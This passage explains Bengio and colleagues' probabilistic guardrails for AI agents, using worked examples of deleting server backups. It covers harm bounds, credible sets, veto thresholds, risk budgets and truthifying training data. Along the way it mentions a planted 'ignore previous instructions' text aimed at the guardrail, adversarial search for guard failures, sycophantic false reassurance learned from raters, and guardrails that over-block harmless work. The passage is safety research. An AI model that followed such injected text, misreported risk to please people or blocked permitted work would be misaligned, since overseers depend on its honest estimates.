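$$h_t(\tau^*) = \frac{w_t(\tau^*)\,h_t(\tau^*)}{w_t(\tau^*)} \;\le\; \frac{w_t(\tau^*)\,h_t(\tau^*)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)} \;\le\; \sup_\tau \frac{w_t(\tau)\,h_t(\tau)}{\delta\,P(\tau^*)}.$$

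The last step replaces the true theory's unknown product with the largest product of any theory. The result is the weak bound (Proposition 4.3), which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ at all times and for every action.

For the directory, the largest product is 0.024. With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, the bound is 0.024 / (0.05 × 0.1), or 4.8. This is correct but useless, because no probability can exceed 1. The average is also at least as large as the true theory's product, so it gives a bound in the same way, but that bound is higher, at 7.7.

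In his February 2024 post, Bengio suggested an earlier version of the rule, which rejects an action if the joint probability of some theory and the harm (the product in the table) exceeds a threshold. Because the bound is weak, that threshold would have to be very strict. Guaranteeing a true risk below 0.05 with the same δ and prior would require a threshold of 0.05 × 0.005, or 0.00025, so even the intact-copy theory, with a product of 0.0007, would lead to a veto.

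A stronger bound comes from deciding which theories to take seriously and then ignoring how their weights compare. Bengio and colleagues adopt the credible set that Cohen and colleagues defined. Rank the theories by posterior, with $\tau_1$ the most probable. A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories ranked above it:

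$$S_\alpha = \left\{\tau_n : w_t(\tau_n) \ge \alpha \sum_{m \le n} w_t(\tau_m)\right\}.$$

This fraction is always 1 for the top-ranked theory, which here is the intact-copy theory. The late-copy theory has 0.25 out of a combined 0.95, or 0.263. The partial-copy theory has 0.04 out of 0.99, or 0.040, and the lost-key theory has 0.01 out of 1, or 0.010. With α at 0.1, the set contains the intact-copy and late-copy theories. Lowering α to 0.03 adds the partial-copy theory, and lowering it to 0.005 adds the lost-key theory.

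The set always contains the most probable theory. It is also finite for any α above zero, because each member must increase the running total by at least a fixed proportion and the total cannot exceed one. If the top theory has a posterior of 0.70 and α is 0.005, the set has at most 72 members, even if there are infinitely many theories.

The cautious estimate is the highest harm probability in the set. If α is smaller than $\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the set contains the true theory at all times (Proposition 4.4). The proof needs only Proposition 4.2, by which the true theory's posterior stays at or above $\delta P(\tau^*)$ and so above α. Since no combined posterior exceeds one, the true theory always meets the condition for membership. Whenever it is in the set, its harm probability cannot exceed the set's maximum. This gives the strong bound (Proposition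 4.5):

$$h_t(\tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in S_\alpha} h_t(\tau) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } x, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

As before, $x$ is the context together with the proposed action. Unlike the weak bound, this one cannot exceed one, because it is the harm probability of some theory. The argument is the same as for the original committee, except that the correct theory is now a member with high probability rather than with certainty.

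### The same deletion under different rules

The table below applies each rule to the directory. The last column gives α divided by 0.05, which is the prior that the true theory must have for the strong bound to hold with 95 percent probability.

| Rule | Estimate | Decision at C = 0.05 | Prior needed on the true theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior predictive | 0.0387 | Allow | |
| Largest product (Prop. 3.3) | 0.6 | Block | |
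| Credible set, α = 0.1 | 0.02 | Allow | Above 2, which is impossible |
| Credible set, α = 0.03 | 0.6 | Block | Above 0.6 |
| Credible set, α = 0.005 | 0.9 | Block | Above 0.1 |

All five rows use the same theories, posteriors and harm probabilities, so the estimates differ only because the rules combine them differently. Taking a maximum is cautious only if the set includes the dangerous theories. With α at 0.1, the set excludes the partial-copy and lost-key theories, which together contribute 0.033 of the average's 0.0387, so the maximum is lower than the average.

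The cautious estimate also changes in jumps. Suppose α is 0.03 and new evidence lowers the posterior of the partial-copy theory from 0.04 to 0.029, with the difference going to the intact-copy theory. The partial-copy theory drops out of the credible set and the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.02, so the guardrail permits an action it would have vetoed. The average falls only from 0.0387 to about 0.032. A guardrail based on the credible set can therefore reverse its decision because of a small change in the evidence or a small error in computing a posterior.

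### The price of the guarantee

The condition on α is hard to meet because α has to be small compared with the prior of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory that is. An α of 0.03 gives a 95 percent guarantee only if the true theory had a prior above 0.6. At most one theory can have a prior that high, so the guarantee applies only if the theory the predictor rated most probable before seeing any data is the true one. An α of 0.005 gives the same guarantee if the true theory had any prior above 0.1. For a prior of exactly 0.1, α has to be slightly smaller, which doesn't change the set or the estimate of 0.9.

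People can instead keep α and accept a weaker guarantee. The chance that the true theory is ever missing from the set is at most α divided by that theory's prior. With α at 0.03 and a prior of 0.1, the bound is 30 percent.

Suppose each of the four theories started with a prior of 0.25. A 95 percent guarantee then requires α below 0.0125. With α at 0.012, the set excludes only the lost-key theory, whose posterior is now 0.01, and the estimate is 0.6. The lost-key theory might still be true, but if it were, its posterior would have had at most a 5 percent chance of ever falling below 0.0125. Leaving it out is like rejecting a hypothesis in a statistical test because the data would be too surprising if it were correct.

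Realistic priors are far smaller than 0.25. Under the prior that Bengio favours, which halves with every extra bit of description, a theory that takes 100 bits to write down (about a dozen characters of text) has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For a 95 percent guarantee, α would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³². A set that admits theories with so little support will often lead to a veto. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior of the truth. They acknowledge that designers have to estimate this prior and that they can offer no general guidance on how.

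Collecting data before relying on the guardrail makes the condition easier to meet. Ville's inequality can start from any point in the sequence, with the posterior at that point replacing the prior. If early data have raised the true theory's posterior to 0.5, an α of 0.02 limits the chance of losing that theory later to 4 percent. Cohen and colleagues note that the true theory's posterior nearly doubles whenever theories holding half the weight confidently predict the wrong observation. About 100 such observations would make up for a prior of 100 bits.

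Eliminating rival theories takes much longer if they agree with the true one almost everywhere. In the worst case Cohen and colleagues describe, one rival makes a wrong prediction at the first step, another at the second, and so on, so each observation eliminates only one of them. Theories about rare disasters may well be like this, since they can make the same predictions about every ordinary day and differ only about emergencies.

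A simulation by Cohen and colleagues shows that a tiny α can be practical when theories make frequent, testable predictions. In the simulation, a program learns to recommend restaurants to three clients of a travel agency by watching a human employee. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the employee chooses each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. This gives about half a million theories of how the employee chooses. The program gives each possible recommendation the lowest probability that any theory in the credible set assigns to it, and it asks the employee whenever these probabilities don't produce a recommendation.

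The simulation set α at 10⁻¹⁴. If all the theories start with equal priors, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about 5 in a billion. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. But the program could ask someone who knew the right answer, and every answer helped it distinguish between theories. A guardrail that blocks a deletion gets no such feedback, because the deletion's effects are never observed.

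Cohen and colleagues prove that the theories in the credible set come to agree about what can be observed, because their predictions of the next observation converge to those of the true theory. The total squared error over all time is at most $\alpha^{-3}(24/P(\tau^*) + 12)$. With α at 0.005 and a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, this bound is about 2 billion. The squared error at each step is at most one, so the bound allows large errors for the first 2 billion steps. Actual convergence may be much faster, and Cohen and colleagues do not know whether the dependence on α can be improved.

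Theories that agree about every observation can still disagree about harm, as the rival theories of occurred and recorded harm do. Theories can also keep disagreeing about the effect of an action that the guardrail never allows. Bengio and colleagues therefore list excessive caution as an open problem, since a simple theory might fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. In their toy experiment with a simulated slot machine, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action.

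### What the bound guarantees

The strong bound assumes that the true theory correctly describes the world. If α is less than δ times that theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the cautious estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every time and for every context and action. The probability is over the data the world might produce, so setting δ to 0.05 does not mean that the estimate will be too low for 5 percent of actions. In an unlucky sequence of data, the true theory may drop out of the set early and stay out, and many estimates may be too low.

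An allowed action can still cause harm. If the threshold C is 0.05, an action with a true risk of up to 0.05 can pass even when the bound holds. The bound also has a 5 percent chance, $\delta$, of failing. For a single action, the chance that the guardrail allows it and it causes harm is therefore guaranteed to be at most $\delta + C$, or 10 percent.

To guard against catastrophes, people might lower C to one in a million, but with δ still at 0.05, the theorem would guarantee only a limit of about 5 percent. To guarantee a limit of two in a million, they would have to lower δ to one in a million as well. With a prior of 0.1 on the true theory, α would then have to be below 10⁻⁷, and the credible set would include theories with hardly any support. The actual risk could be much lower than the guaranteed limit, but the theorem would not prove it.

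The posterior predictive, which averages the theories' predictions, is calibrated over many draws if each draw takes the true theory from the prior and the data from that theory. It may still be badly wrong when the prior gives the true theory little weight. The strong bound protects against this for every theory whose prior probability is above $\alpha/\delta$, but it is less accurate than the average.

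### What the bound assumes

All these results depend on realizability, the assumption that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without it. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with a prior above zero are that it lands heads 60 percent of the time and that it lands heads 40 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60 percent theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Once there have been 17 more heads than tails, the odds are almost 1,000 to 1 in favour of a false theory. With a fair coin, this will happen infinitely often, and so will the reverse. The posterior therefore never converges, even with unlimited independent data.

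The same failure would undermine a guardrail. If the true risk of a deletion is 0.5 and every available theory puts it below 0.1, no choice of α produces a high enough estimate. Cohen and colleagues consider realizability infeasible in many real contexts. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues still require it, arguing that natural language, mathematics and code of unlimited length can express every known scientific model.

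Countability is easier to accept. Computer programs are finite strings of symbols, so they can be listed in order of length. A theory with a continuous parameter becomes countable if its designers restrict that parameter to values a program can write down.

The proofs also assume exact posteriors, which no practical system could compute for a realistic set of theories. If the predictor overlooks the partial-copy theory, the other posteriors rise slightly, and with α at 0.03 the cautious estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.02. But Bengio argues that including a false theory leads at worst to too much caution, because the correct theory is still under consideration.

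That reply can fail if the false theory receives so much weight that it pushes more cautious theories out of the set. Suppose a false theory under which the deletion is almost harmless, with a risk of 0.001, wrongly receives 90 percent of the posterior. The four original theories then shrink to a tenth of their former weight. With α at 0.03, the set contains only the false theory and the intact-copy theory, and the cautious estimate falls to 0.001, making the guardrail less cautious.

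Bengio expects the approximation to approach the exact posterior as computing power grows, even with limited data. One of his co-authors, introducing their work on an online forum, conceded that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part and described the ambition as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. That description is fair, since the theorems show what would follow from having the right posteriors but not how to obtain them.

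In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues replace the most pessimistic plausible theory with an approximation of the posterior predictive, which for the directory would be 0.0387. The guardrail looks at how much an action raises this estimate compared with abstaining. The system therefore does not have to search for the most pessimistic theory, and people do not have to choose α. But the paper's safety result covers only the risk according to the posterior, which may differ from the risk in the world. If the data have left the partial-copy theory with too little weight, even a predictor that matches the posterior perfectly will underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards as a separate question, which their theorems do not settle.

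## Setting the threshold and handling a veto

A starting point for choosing the veto threshold C is to compare the cost of a needless refusal with the cost of the harm. If a needless refusal costs the company $50 of staff time and losing the records would cost $5,000, the deletion is worth allowing only when the probability of loss is below 50/5,000, or 0.01. For records worth $5 million, the threshold is 0.00001. However, this method requires putting a price on the harm, which people may be unwilling to do for a death, and it considers each action separately.

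### The exploding bandit

In the Bayesian oracle paper, Bengio and colleagues compared several guardrails at different thresholds in a simulated "bandit", a slot machine with several levers. Theirs has ten levers, and each is an action with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. An action's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and the actual reward varies around this average with a standard deviation of one. There are 1,024 possible lists, and each is a theory with the same prior probability. The agent updates its beliefs after every pull and chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards.

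If the reward from a pull exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The limit equals the highest average reward among the ten actions, so the best action has a harm probability of 0.5. That probability falls to 0.16 for an action whose average is one point lower, 0.023 for two points lower and 0.0013 for three. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects all ten actions.

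The experiment compares four guardrails over 10,000 episodes. One uses the true harm probability, which the others don't have. The other three use rules from the previous section: the posterior predictive, the largest-product rule and the cautious estimate. The proof behind the largest-product rule assumes independent observations and distinct theories, but neither assumption holds in the bandit.

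With the cheating guardrail, no agents died when C was small enough, but the death rate was moderately high at C = 0.1. This guardrail estimates risk perfectly, so the deaths were due entirely to the threshold. At C = 0.1 it allows actions with a 2.3 percent risk of death, and an agent that takes such an action at all 25 steps has a 44 percent chance of dying. The posterior predictive guardrail also prevented all deaths at small C, but allowed slightly more than the cheating guardrail at larger C.

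With the cautious estimate, the outcome depended on α. When α was low, the guardrail rejected almost every action, which kept the agent alive but left little reward available to it. When α was high, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. These actions have the highest average reward, and many of the mistaken theories predict a lower reward for them than they actually give.

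The guardrails can disagree on the first decision of an episode. Suppose the limit is 5 and an action has five features. Under one in 32 theories, all five features add to the reward, so the harm probability is 0.5. The average over all 1,024 theories is about 0.048. At C = 0.1, the posterior predictive guardrail allows the action, while the cautious one blocks it if the credible set contains at least one theory that predicts 0.5. The largest-product rule also blocks it, because when all theories have equal weight, the theory with the highest harm probability has the largest product.

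At this point, the number of theories in the credible set depends only on α. An α of 0.1 admits ten theories and an α of 0.01 admits 100. The guarantee from the previous section holds with a probability of at least 1 − α/P(τ*), where P(τ*), the prior of the true theory, is 1/1,024 here. This bound is above zero only if α is below about 0.001, and any α that small admits all 1,024 theories. An α of 0.0001, for example, gives a guarantee of about 90 percent. So a guardrail with any guarantee has to start by judging every action by the theory that predicts the worst outcome for it. If it then rejects everything, the agent never collects the evidence that would rule those theories out.

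Safety and usefulness conflict more sharply in this game than they would on a server, because the reward itself kills the agent. On a server, deleting a useless duplicate is both useful and safe. The game also favours the posterior predictive, because the experiment draws the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the guardrail uses as its prior. This match makes the average calibrated from the start, but nobody can arrange it for a company's backups.

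### Dividing a risk budget

Bengio and colleagues point out that if each of the 25 actions in a bandit episode had a harm probability of 0.1, the agent would die with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 0.93. To limit the total probability of harm, people can set a budget and divide it among the actions, because the probability of at least one harm is never more than the sum of the individual probabilities. A budget of 0.05 over 25 steps allows 0.002 per step. In the bandit, that limit would rule out every action within two points of the best.

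An equal division wastes much of the budget on steps that carry hardly any risk. The scaffold can instead subtract each action's estimated risk from the budget as the agent works. Suppose the agent on the server has a budget of 0.01 for the day. Forty routine commands, each with an estimated risk of 0.0001, use 0.004, and a deletion uses another 0.004. That leaves 0.002, so the scaffold blocks a command with an estimated risk of 0.003 that it would have allowed at the start of the day.

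This method keeps the total risk within the budget even if the actions affect one another, as long as each estimate accounts for everything that has happened so far and is never below the true risk. With the cautious estimate, the total risk must also include δ, the probability that the bound on harm fails. δ is added only once because the bound covers all the steps together.

The limit applies only to the agent and period that the budget covers. An agent that uses up a fresh budget of 0.01 every day has about a 97 percent chance of causing at least one loss within a year. A company that gives 1,000 agents the same daily budget could see ten losses a day.

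### Absolute and relative thresholds

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a different kind of threshold, which limits how much the system may raise the risk compared with abstaining. They measure the rise in log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement. Write $p_1$ for the estimated probability of H if the system acts and $p_0$ for the probability if it abstains. The guardrail blocks the action if

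$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \;\ge\; \lambda.$$

The paper states this rule for a predictor that either releases an answer or withholds it, but the same comparison works for an agent's actions. When both probabilities are small, the difference is close to the logarithm of their ratio, so setting λ to 0.69 blocks any action that roughly doubles the risk.

| Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it acts | Rise in log-odds | Decision at C = 0.01 | Decision at λ = 0.6 |
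|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Allow | Block |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 | Block | Allow |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | None (it falls) | Block | Allow |

The two thresholds can lead to opposite decisions. Raising the probability of H from 0.20 to 0.30 adds 100 times as much probability as raising it from 0.001 to 0.002, but it adds less to the log-odds. If H is a patient's death and the same decision comes up 1,000 times, the first increase leads to 100 more deaths on average and the second to one. A guardrail with a λ of 0.6 would allow the first increase and veto the second.

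The relative threshold works better than an absolute one when the situation is already dangerous. The last row of the table is the treatment from Richens and colleagues, which lowers a patient's risk of death from 0.5 to 0.2. An absolute threshold of 0.01 blocks the treatment because the remaining risk is above 0.01. The relative threshold allows it because it lowers the risk, and people don't have to decide how much background risk is acceptable.

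A limit of 0.01 on the plain difference, $p_1 - p_0$, would give the sensible answer in all three rows, but this kind of limit is less suitable for catastrophes. A rise from one in a billion to one in a million is negligible as a difference, yet it adds 6.9 to the log-odds, and people may well want to block the action. The relative threshold might also fail to block it, because the 2026 paper keeps the log-odds finite by replacing any probability below some small number ε with ε itself. If ε were 0.0001, both probabilities would be replaced with 0.0001 and the calculated rise would be zero.

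Both kinds of threshold must allow for estimation errors. If the predictor is always within 0.003 of the posterior probability, blocking everything above 0.007 keeps the posterior risk of allowed actions no higher than 0.01. The same error matters far more for a relative threshold when risks are low, because a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 could appear as a steep fall or a tenfold increase.

Small relative increases can also build up. Suppose λ is 0.6 and each of ten actions raises the log-odds by 0.5. The guardrail allows all ten because it compares each action with abstaining at that moment, when the earlier actions have already raised the risk. Together they add 5 to the log-odds and raise the risk from 0.001 to about 0.13.

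A relative threshold can allow a harmful action when another pending action would cause the same harm. Suppose two commands are waiting to run and either would wipe the directory. If the predictor, when assessing each command, predicts that the other will run, neither adds risk compared with abstaining. The relative threshold therefore allows both, whereas an absolute threshold would block them.

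Because of such effects, the 2026 safety argument needs a limit on the whole deployment as well as on each release. Bengio and colleagues define this second limit by comparing the guarded system with one that always abstains. Before developers can divide this limit among the releases, they have to show how the increases from individual releases combine over a deployment of limited length. The paper leaves running budgets, resets and thresholds that change over time to future work.

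### After a veto

A veto leaves the task unfinished, so the scaffold needs a rule for what to do next. In the bandit, the episode ends when no action passes, and the agent loses only further rewards. The main analysis in the 2026 paper also assumes that abstaining is the conservative choice. Bengio and colleagues note that a threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, and that an agent needs a conservative default action or policy.

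On the server, doing nothing would let the disk fill up until the system crashed. A better default is to pause the jobs that write the most data, which an administrator can reverse within minutes. Developers can choose and test this default in advance, whereas the agent has to come up with its proposals while it runs.

The scaffold can also ask the agent for a safer alternative, but every new proposal gives the predictor another chance to make a mistake. Suppose all the alternatives are dangerous and the predictor wrongly passes one in a hundred. After 50 attempts, the chance that it has passed at least one is about 40 percent, even if the agent is not looking for weaknesses. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk.

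Another option is to involve a person, who can either approve the blocked action or take over the task. Taking over is safer. Cohen and Hutter (2020) warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a human mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. For example, an administrator might approve a 40-step clean-up script that they would never have written themselves.

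In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) build this kind of handover into the agent itself. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids untried schemes that might plausibly lead to the negative one. Whenever the value it predicts drops below a fixed threshold, an override gives control to a safe mentor. They prove that the agent needs the mentor's guidance less and less often, while its average shortfall against a benchmark shrinks towards zero. The design depends on a safe mentor who can take over when needed.

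In medicine, there may be no safe default and no time to wait for a person. In a hypothetical case, an agent controls the pump that keeps up a patient's blood pressure. The agent proposes a higher dose, and the guardrail blocks it because the estimated risk of a fatal heart rhythm is 3 percent, above the threshold C of 1 percent. Stopping the pump would probably kill the patient. Keeping the present dose and calling a nurse is better, but if the pressure is falling, a five-minute wait might carry a 10 percent risk. All three options exceed the threshold, so a rule that can only block actions can't help choose among them.

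The scaffold could instead choose the option with the lowest estimated risk, counting waiting as an option. The predictor would then have to assess waiting as carefully as the proposed dose. The cautious estimate works poorly for this comparison because it may take the highest risk for the dose from one theory and the highest risk for waiting from another, when the two theories cannot both be true of the patient.

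### When a guardrail is too cautious

Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor as a remedy for excessive caution. The mentor would supply evidence about harmless actions that the guardrail always blocks. Suppose a theory with a posterior of 0.2 predicts that deleting year-old log files has a 0.5 chance of breaking the billing system, while the only other theory gives a risk of 0.001. With α at 0.005, the cautious estimate is 0.5 and the guardrail blocks the deletion. Each time an administrator deletes such files without trouble, the odds of the pessimistic theory fall by about half. After six deletions, that theory drops out of the credible set.

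A less pessimistic theory takes much longer to remove. If its risk estimate is 0.02, the guardrail still blocks the deletion at C = 0.01, but removing the theory takes about 200 demonstrations.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a mentor can overcome an idealized agent's excessive caution. The agent ranks its world models by posterior probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β, and plans for the worst case among them. At each step, it also samples a world model and a mentor model from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent therefore asks for help most often when the mentor might do much better.

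In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, for any event in a broad class that the designers choose, a high enough β makes it very likely that the agent never causes the event for the first time. For example, if nobody has ever erased the customer database, the agent will probably not erase it unless the mentor does so first. The designers do not have to describe the event in advance.

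This protection applies equally to harmless events that have never happened, so the agent may leave good ideas untried until the mentor tries them. Pessimism can also be excessive. Gaskett (2003), whom Cohen and Hutter cite, found in experiments that always planning for the worst case did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are both among the models considered, and in general nobody can compute the agent's posterior in practice.

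Applying the idea to a guardrail raises two further difficulties. First, the idealized agent decides when to ask by comparing rewards, but a guardrail has no rewards to compare, so people have to decide which blocked actions are worth demonstrating. Second, the world models in the proof depend on which action was taken but not on who chose it, whereas a real server's logs record who issued each command. A predictor's theories can therefore include one on which deletions are harmless when the administrator makes them and harmful when the agent does. The administrator's demonstrations provide no evidence against this theory. It might even be true, since administrators often check things that are never logged.

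### What perfect blocking would cost

Better predictions reduce both missed harms and needless vetoes, but for some definitions of harm, no program can eliminate both. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows this for a language model that can produce any finite string of symbols and a policy that forbids some of those strings. A perfect guard would block every forbidden string and allow every permitted one. Such a guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can correctly classify every string.

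A perfect guard would correctly classify every string, so it cannot exist for an undecidable policy. A guard that misclassified only finitely many strings cannot exist either, because adding a list of corrections would make it perfect. Every guard for an undecidable policy therefore makes infinitely many mistakes. If it blocks every forbidden output, it must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

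A ban on programs that would delete the records when run is one example of an undecidable policy. A program could run any calculation and then delete the records. It would reach the deletion only if the calculation ended, so a perfect guard would have to be able to tell which calculations end. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation.

The theorem does not show how often a guard makes mistakes in practice. For any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks everything forbidden and almost never blocks anything permitted, by passing only the permitted strings on a long but finite list. But for an undecidable policy, no single method can construct such a guard from every possible list. The theorem also does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because a finite set of forbidden strings is always decidable. Even then, the perfect guard may be hard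 to find.

A low average error rate offers little protection against people who search for inputs on which the guard fails. Suppose one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker, who gets a forbidden output past the guard 10 percent of the time and then causes $1 million of damage. The expected loss is at least $100 per use, however well the guard performs on the other uses.

A monitor can enforce a list of forbidden commands exactly if it sees each command and can stop it before it runs. The predictive guardrail also checks actions just before they happen, but its H is usually an effect on the world rather than a specific command. The same delete command is harmless if the file is a duplicate but disastrous if it is the only copy, so no list of commands can replace the prediction.

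The theorem rules out a general promise to stop all harm without blocking anything harmless. It is no objection to using a guardrail with a threshold above zero, which allows small risks by design. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy state the tolerated error rate, along with the pattern of use and the kind of adversary for which it applies. C or a risk budget can express the rate, but people still have to specify the other two. The report also warns that stricter blocking can create dangers by withholding warnings and remedies. On the server, a guardrail that blocked nearly everything might also stop the agent from reporting that the nightly backup had failed.

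## Training the predictor to report what is true

Large language models can already estimate the probability of harm when asked, but their training gives little reason to trust the estimates. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues propose changing both the data and the training target so that the predictor estimates how likely a statement is to be true, rather than how likely someone is to write it.

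### What a language model learns from text

Developers first train a language model to predict what a writer would put next, even when the writer is guessing, mistaken or lying. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model can therefore still be wrong about the facts. Suppose administrators answer "yes" 95 percent of the time when a colleague asks whether a directory has a backup, but only 80 percent of those directories have one. A perfectly calibrated model of these conversations gives "yes" a probability of 0.95, which overstates the chance that a backup exists.

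Adding "only make true statements" to the prompt does not reliably fix this. People who receive that instruction still sometimes lie or make mistakes, and a model that imitates them accurately will do the same. The model's answer also depends on the kind of writer the context suggests, so it can change when the facts have not. For example, a hurried engineer in a chat and an investigator writing an incident report would describe the same deletion differently.

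Another problem is that a language model assigns probabilities to words, while a guardrail needs the probability of an event. The model may split its probability among several sentences that describe the same event, such as "the files are safe", "there is a copy" and "nothing will be lost", so no single sentence's probability equals that of the event.

Later training adds another bias. Developers reward answers that human raters prefer, and raters usually see the answer without seeing what happens to the backup. A false reassurance can then get a higher reward than an accurate warning. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* traces sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, to this training. A language model's risk estimates still have some value, and Bengio's short-term plan relies on adapting such models. But the estimates can be too low, which makes the guardrail more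 likely to let a risky action through.

### Separating observations from claims

The proposed remedy starts with the training data, where a process called epistemic contextualization rewrites each source as one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something, with the place and date. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio calls the process "truthification" because every rewritten record is true even if the original text was not.

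The example in the 2026 paper is a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ claiming that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The sentence is rewritten as a record that this claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025, so the predictor can learn from it without treating the claim as true. "The Earth orbits the Sun", by contrast, enters the data as a fact. Claims in scientific papers also count as communication acts, so the predictor need not treat the current consensus as true.

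The same rewriting has to happen when the guardrail is running. Suppose the agent on the server proposes to delete a directory of invoices, and the scaffold has gathered three pieces of context:

- Observation: last night's backup log contains no entry for the invoices directory.
- Communication act: on 3 March Dana, an administrator, wrote in the team chat, "The second site has all our invoices."
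- Communication act: in today's proposal the agent wrote, "This directory is a redundant duplicate."

The predictor receives the agent's assurance only as something the agent wrote. Text planted to manipulate the guardrail is treated the same way. If a file in the directory contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and report no risk, the predictor receives the fact that the file contains those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this rewriting to give partial protection, but not against an attack on the program that does it.

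If that program labels a measurement as a claim, the predictor only loses some information, but labeling a claim as an observation is much worse, because the predictor then treats the claim as certain and no later evidence can lower its probability. If Dana's message had been entered as an observation, the predictor would treat it as certain that the second site has every invoice, and the guardrail would allow the deletion. The proposal therefore treats most sources as communication acts by default. Even observations must be worded carefully, since "the log contains no entry" is safe but "the job made no copy" is already an inference. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the rewriting but no algorithm that could do it for a whole training corpus.

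### The truth of a claim as a hidden variable

A predictor trained on labels alone would learn to predict only who says what. The proposal adds a hidden variable for the truth of each claim so that the predictor can also estimate what is true. A hidden (or latent) variable is a quantity that the records don't settle but that helps explain them. Here, let C be the statement "The second site has all the invoices". Dana may have written the message because C is true, or because the setup guide promised a full backup and nobody checked.

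Suppose C starts with a probability of 0.8 (odds of 4 to 1) and the three records are independent given whether C is true. The results below use invented but plausible figures.

| Record | Probability if C is true | Probability if C is false | Effect on the odds of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's message | 0.3 | 0.1 | Multiplies by 3 |
| The agent's assurance | 0.9 | 0.9 | None |
| No entry in the log | 0.05 | 0.6 | Divides by 12 |

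The odds become 4 × 3 ÷ 12, or 1 to 1, so C has a probability of 0.5. The agent's assurance does not change the odds because the agent would have written it either way. A model that only continued the conversation would have based its output on a text with two assurances and no objection.

The predictor has to learn from data how reliable each kind of speaker is. Write $Q$ for the probabilities it gives. Before seeing Dana's message, it can predict the message by way of C:

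$$Q(\text{message}) = Q(C)\,Q(\text{message} \mid C) + Q(\neg C)\,Q(\text{message} \mid \neg C) = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.26.$$

Training adjusts the quantities on the right to fit a vast number of records, which gives the predictor a probability for C even though no record settles whether C is true. In the talk, Bengio says this step is necessary because factual observations are too scarce to teach the factual mode by themselves. Whenever somebody wrote X, training can force the model to include "X is true" as one possible cause of the statement, and so to estimate whether X is true. The 2026 paper makes this a requirement.

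### Proposing explanations and averaging over them

Answering a question usually involves the truth of more than one claim, so a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes a small set of relevant hidden statements and may also propose how they depend on one another. The predictor then assigns probabilities to the statements.

The scaffold now queries the predictor for the probability of H, the permanent loss of data, if the deletion runs. The Explainer must propose C, because a communication act asserts it. Suppose it also proposes R: "Someone renamed the directory in April, and the backup job no longer finds it." R would explain both why Dana was right in March and why the log has no entry now. The predictor gives R a probability of 0.8 if C is false and, for simplicity, zero if C is true. If R is true, the older invoices are safe and the accounting software may still hold the newer ones,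 so harm is likely but not certain.

| Situation | Probability | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is true | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| C is false and R is true | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| C and R are both false | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |

The products add up to about 0.34, and with a veto threshold of 0.01 the scaffold blocks the deletion. With more hidden statements the number of situations soon becomes too large to list. The system instead draws $K$ samples, each consisting of proposed statements and truth values $z_k$ that the predictor considers likely, and averages the results:

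$$Q(H \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(H \mid x, z_k).$$

A perfectly consistent predictor would not need R. It would give harm a probability of 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.67, whenever C is false, and the total would again be about 0.34. Bengio and colleagues therefore describe the Explainer as an aid to computation, not as an independent source of truth. Real neural networks are not perfectly consistent, and one might answer 0.05 when asked directly because most deletions in its training data were harmless. Spelling out the rename makes a correct answer more likely. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a proof sketch, which can make a conjecture much easier to judge. An administrator can also read the explanation and check whether anyone renamed the directory.

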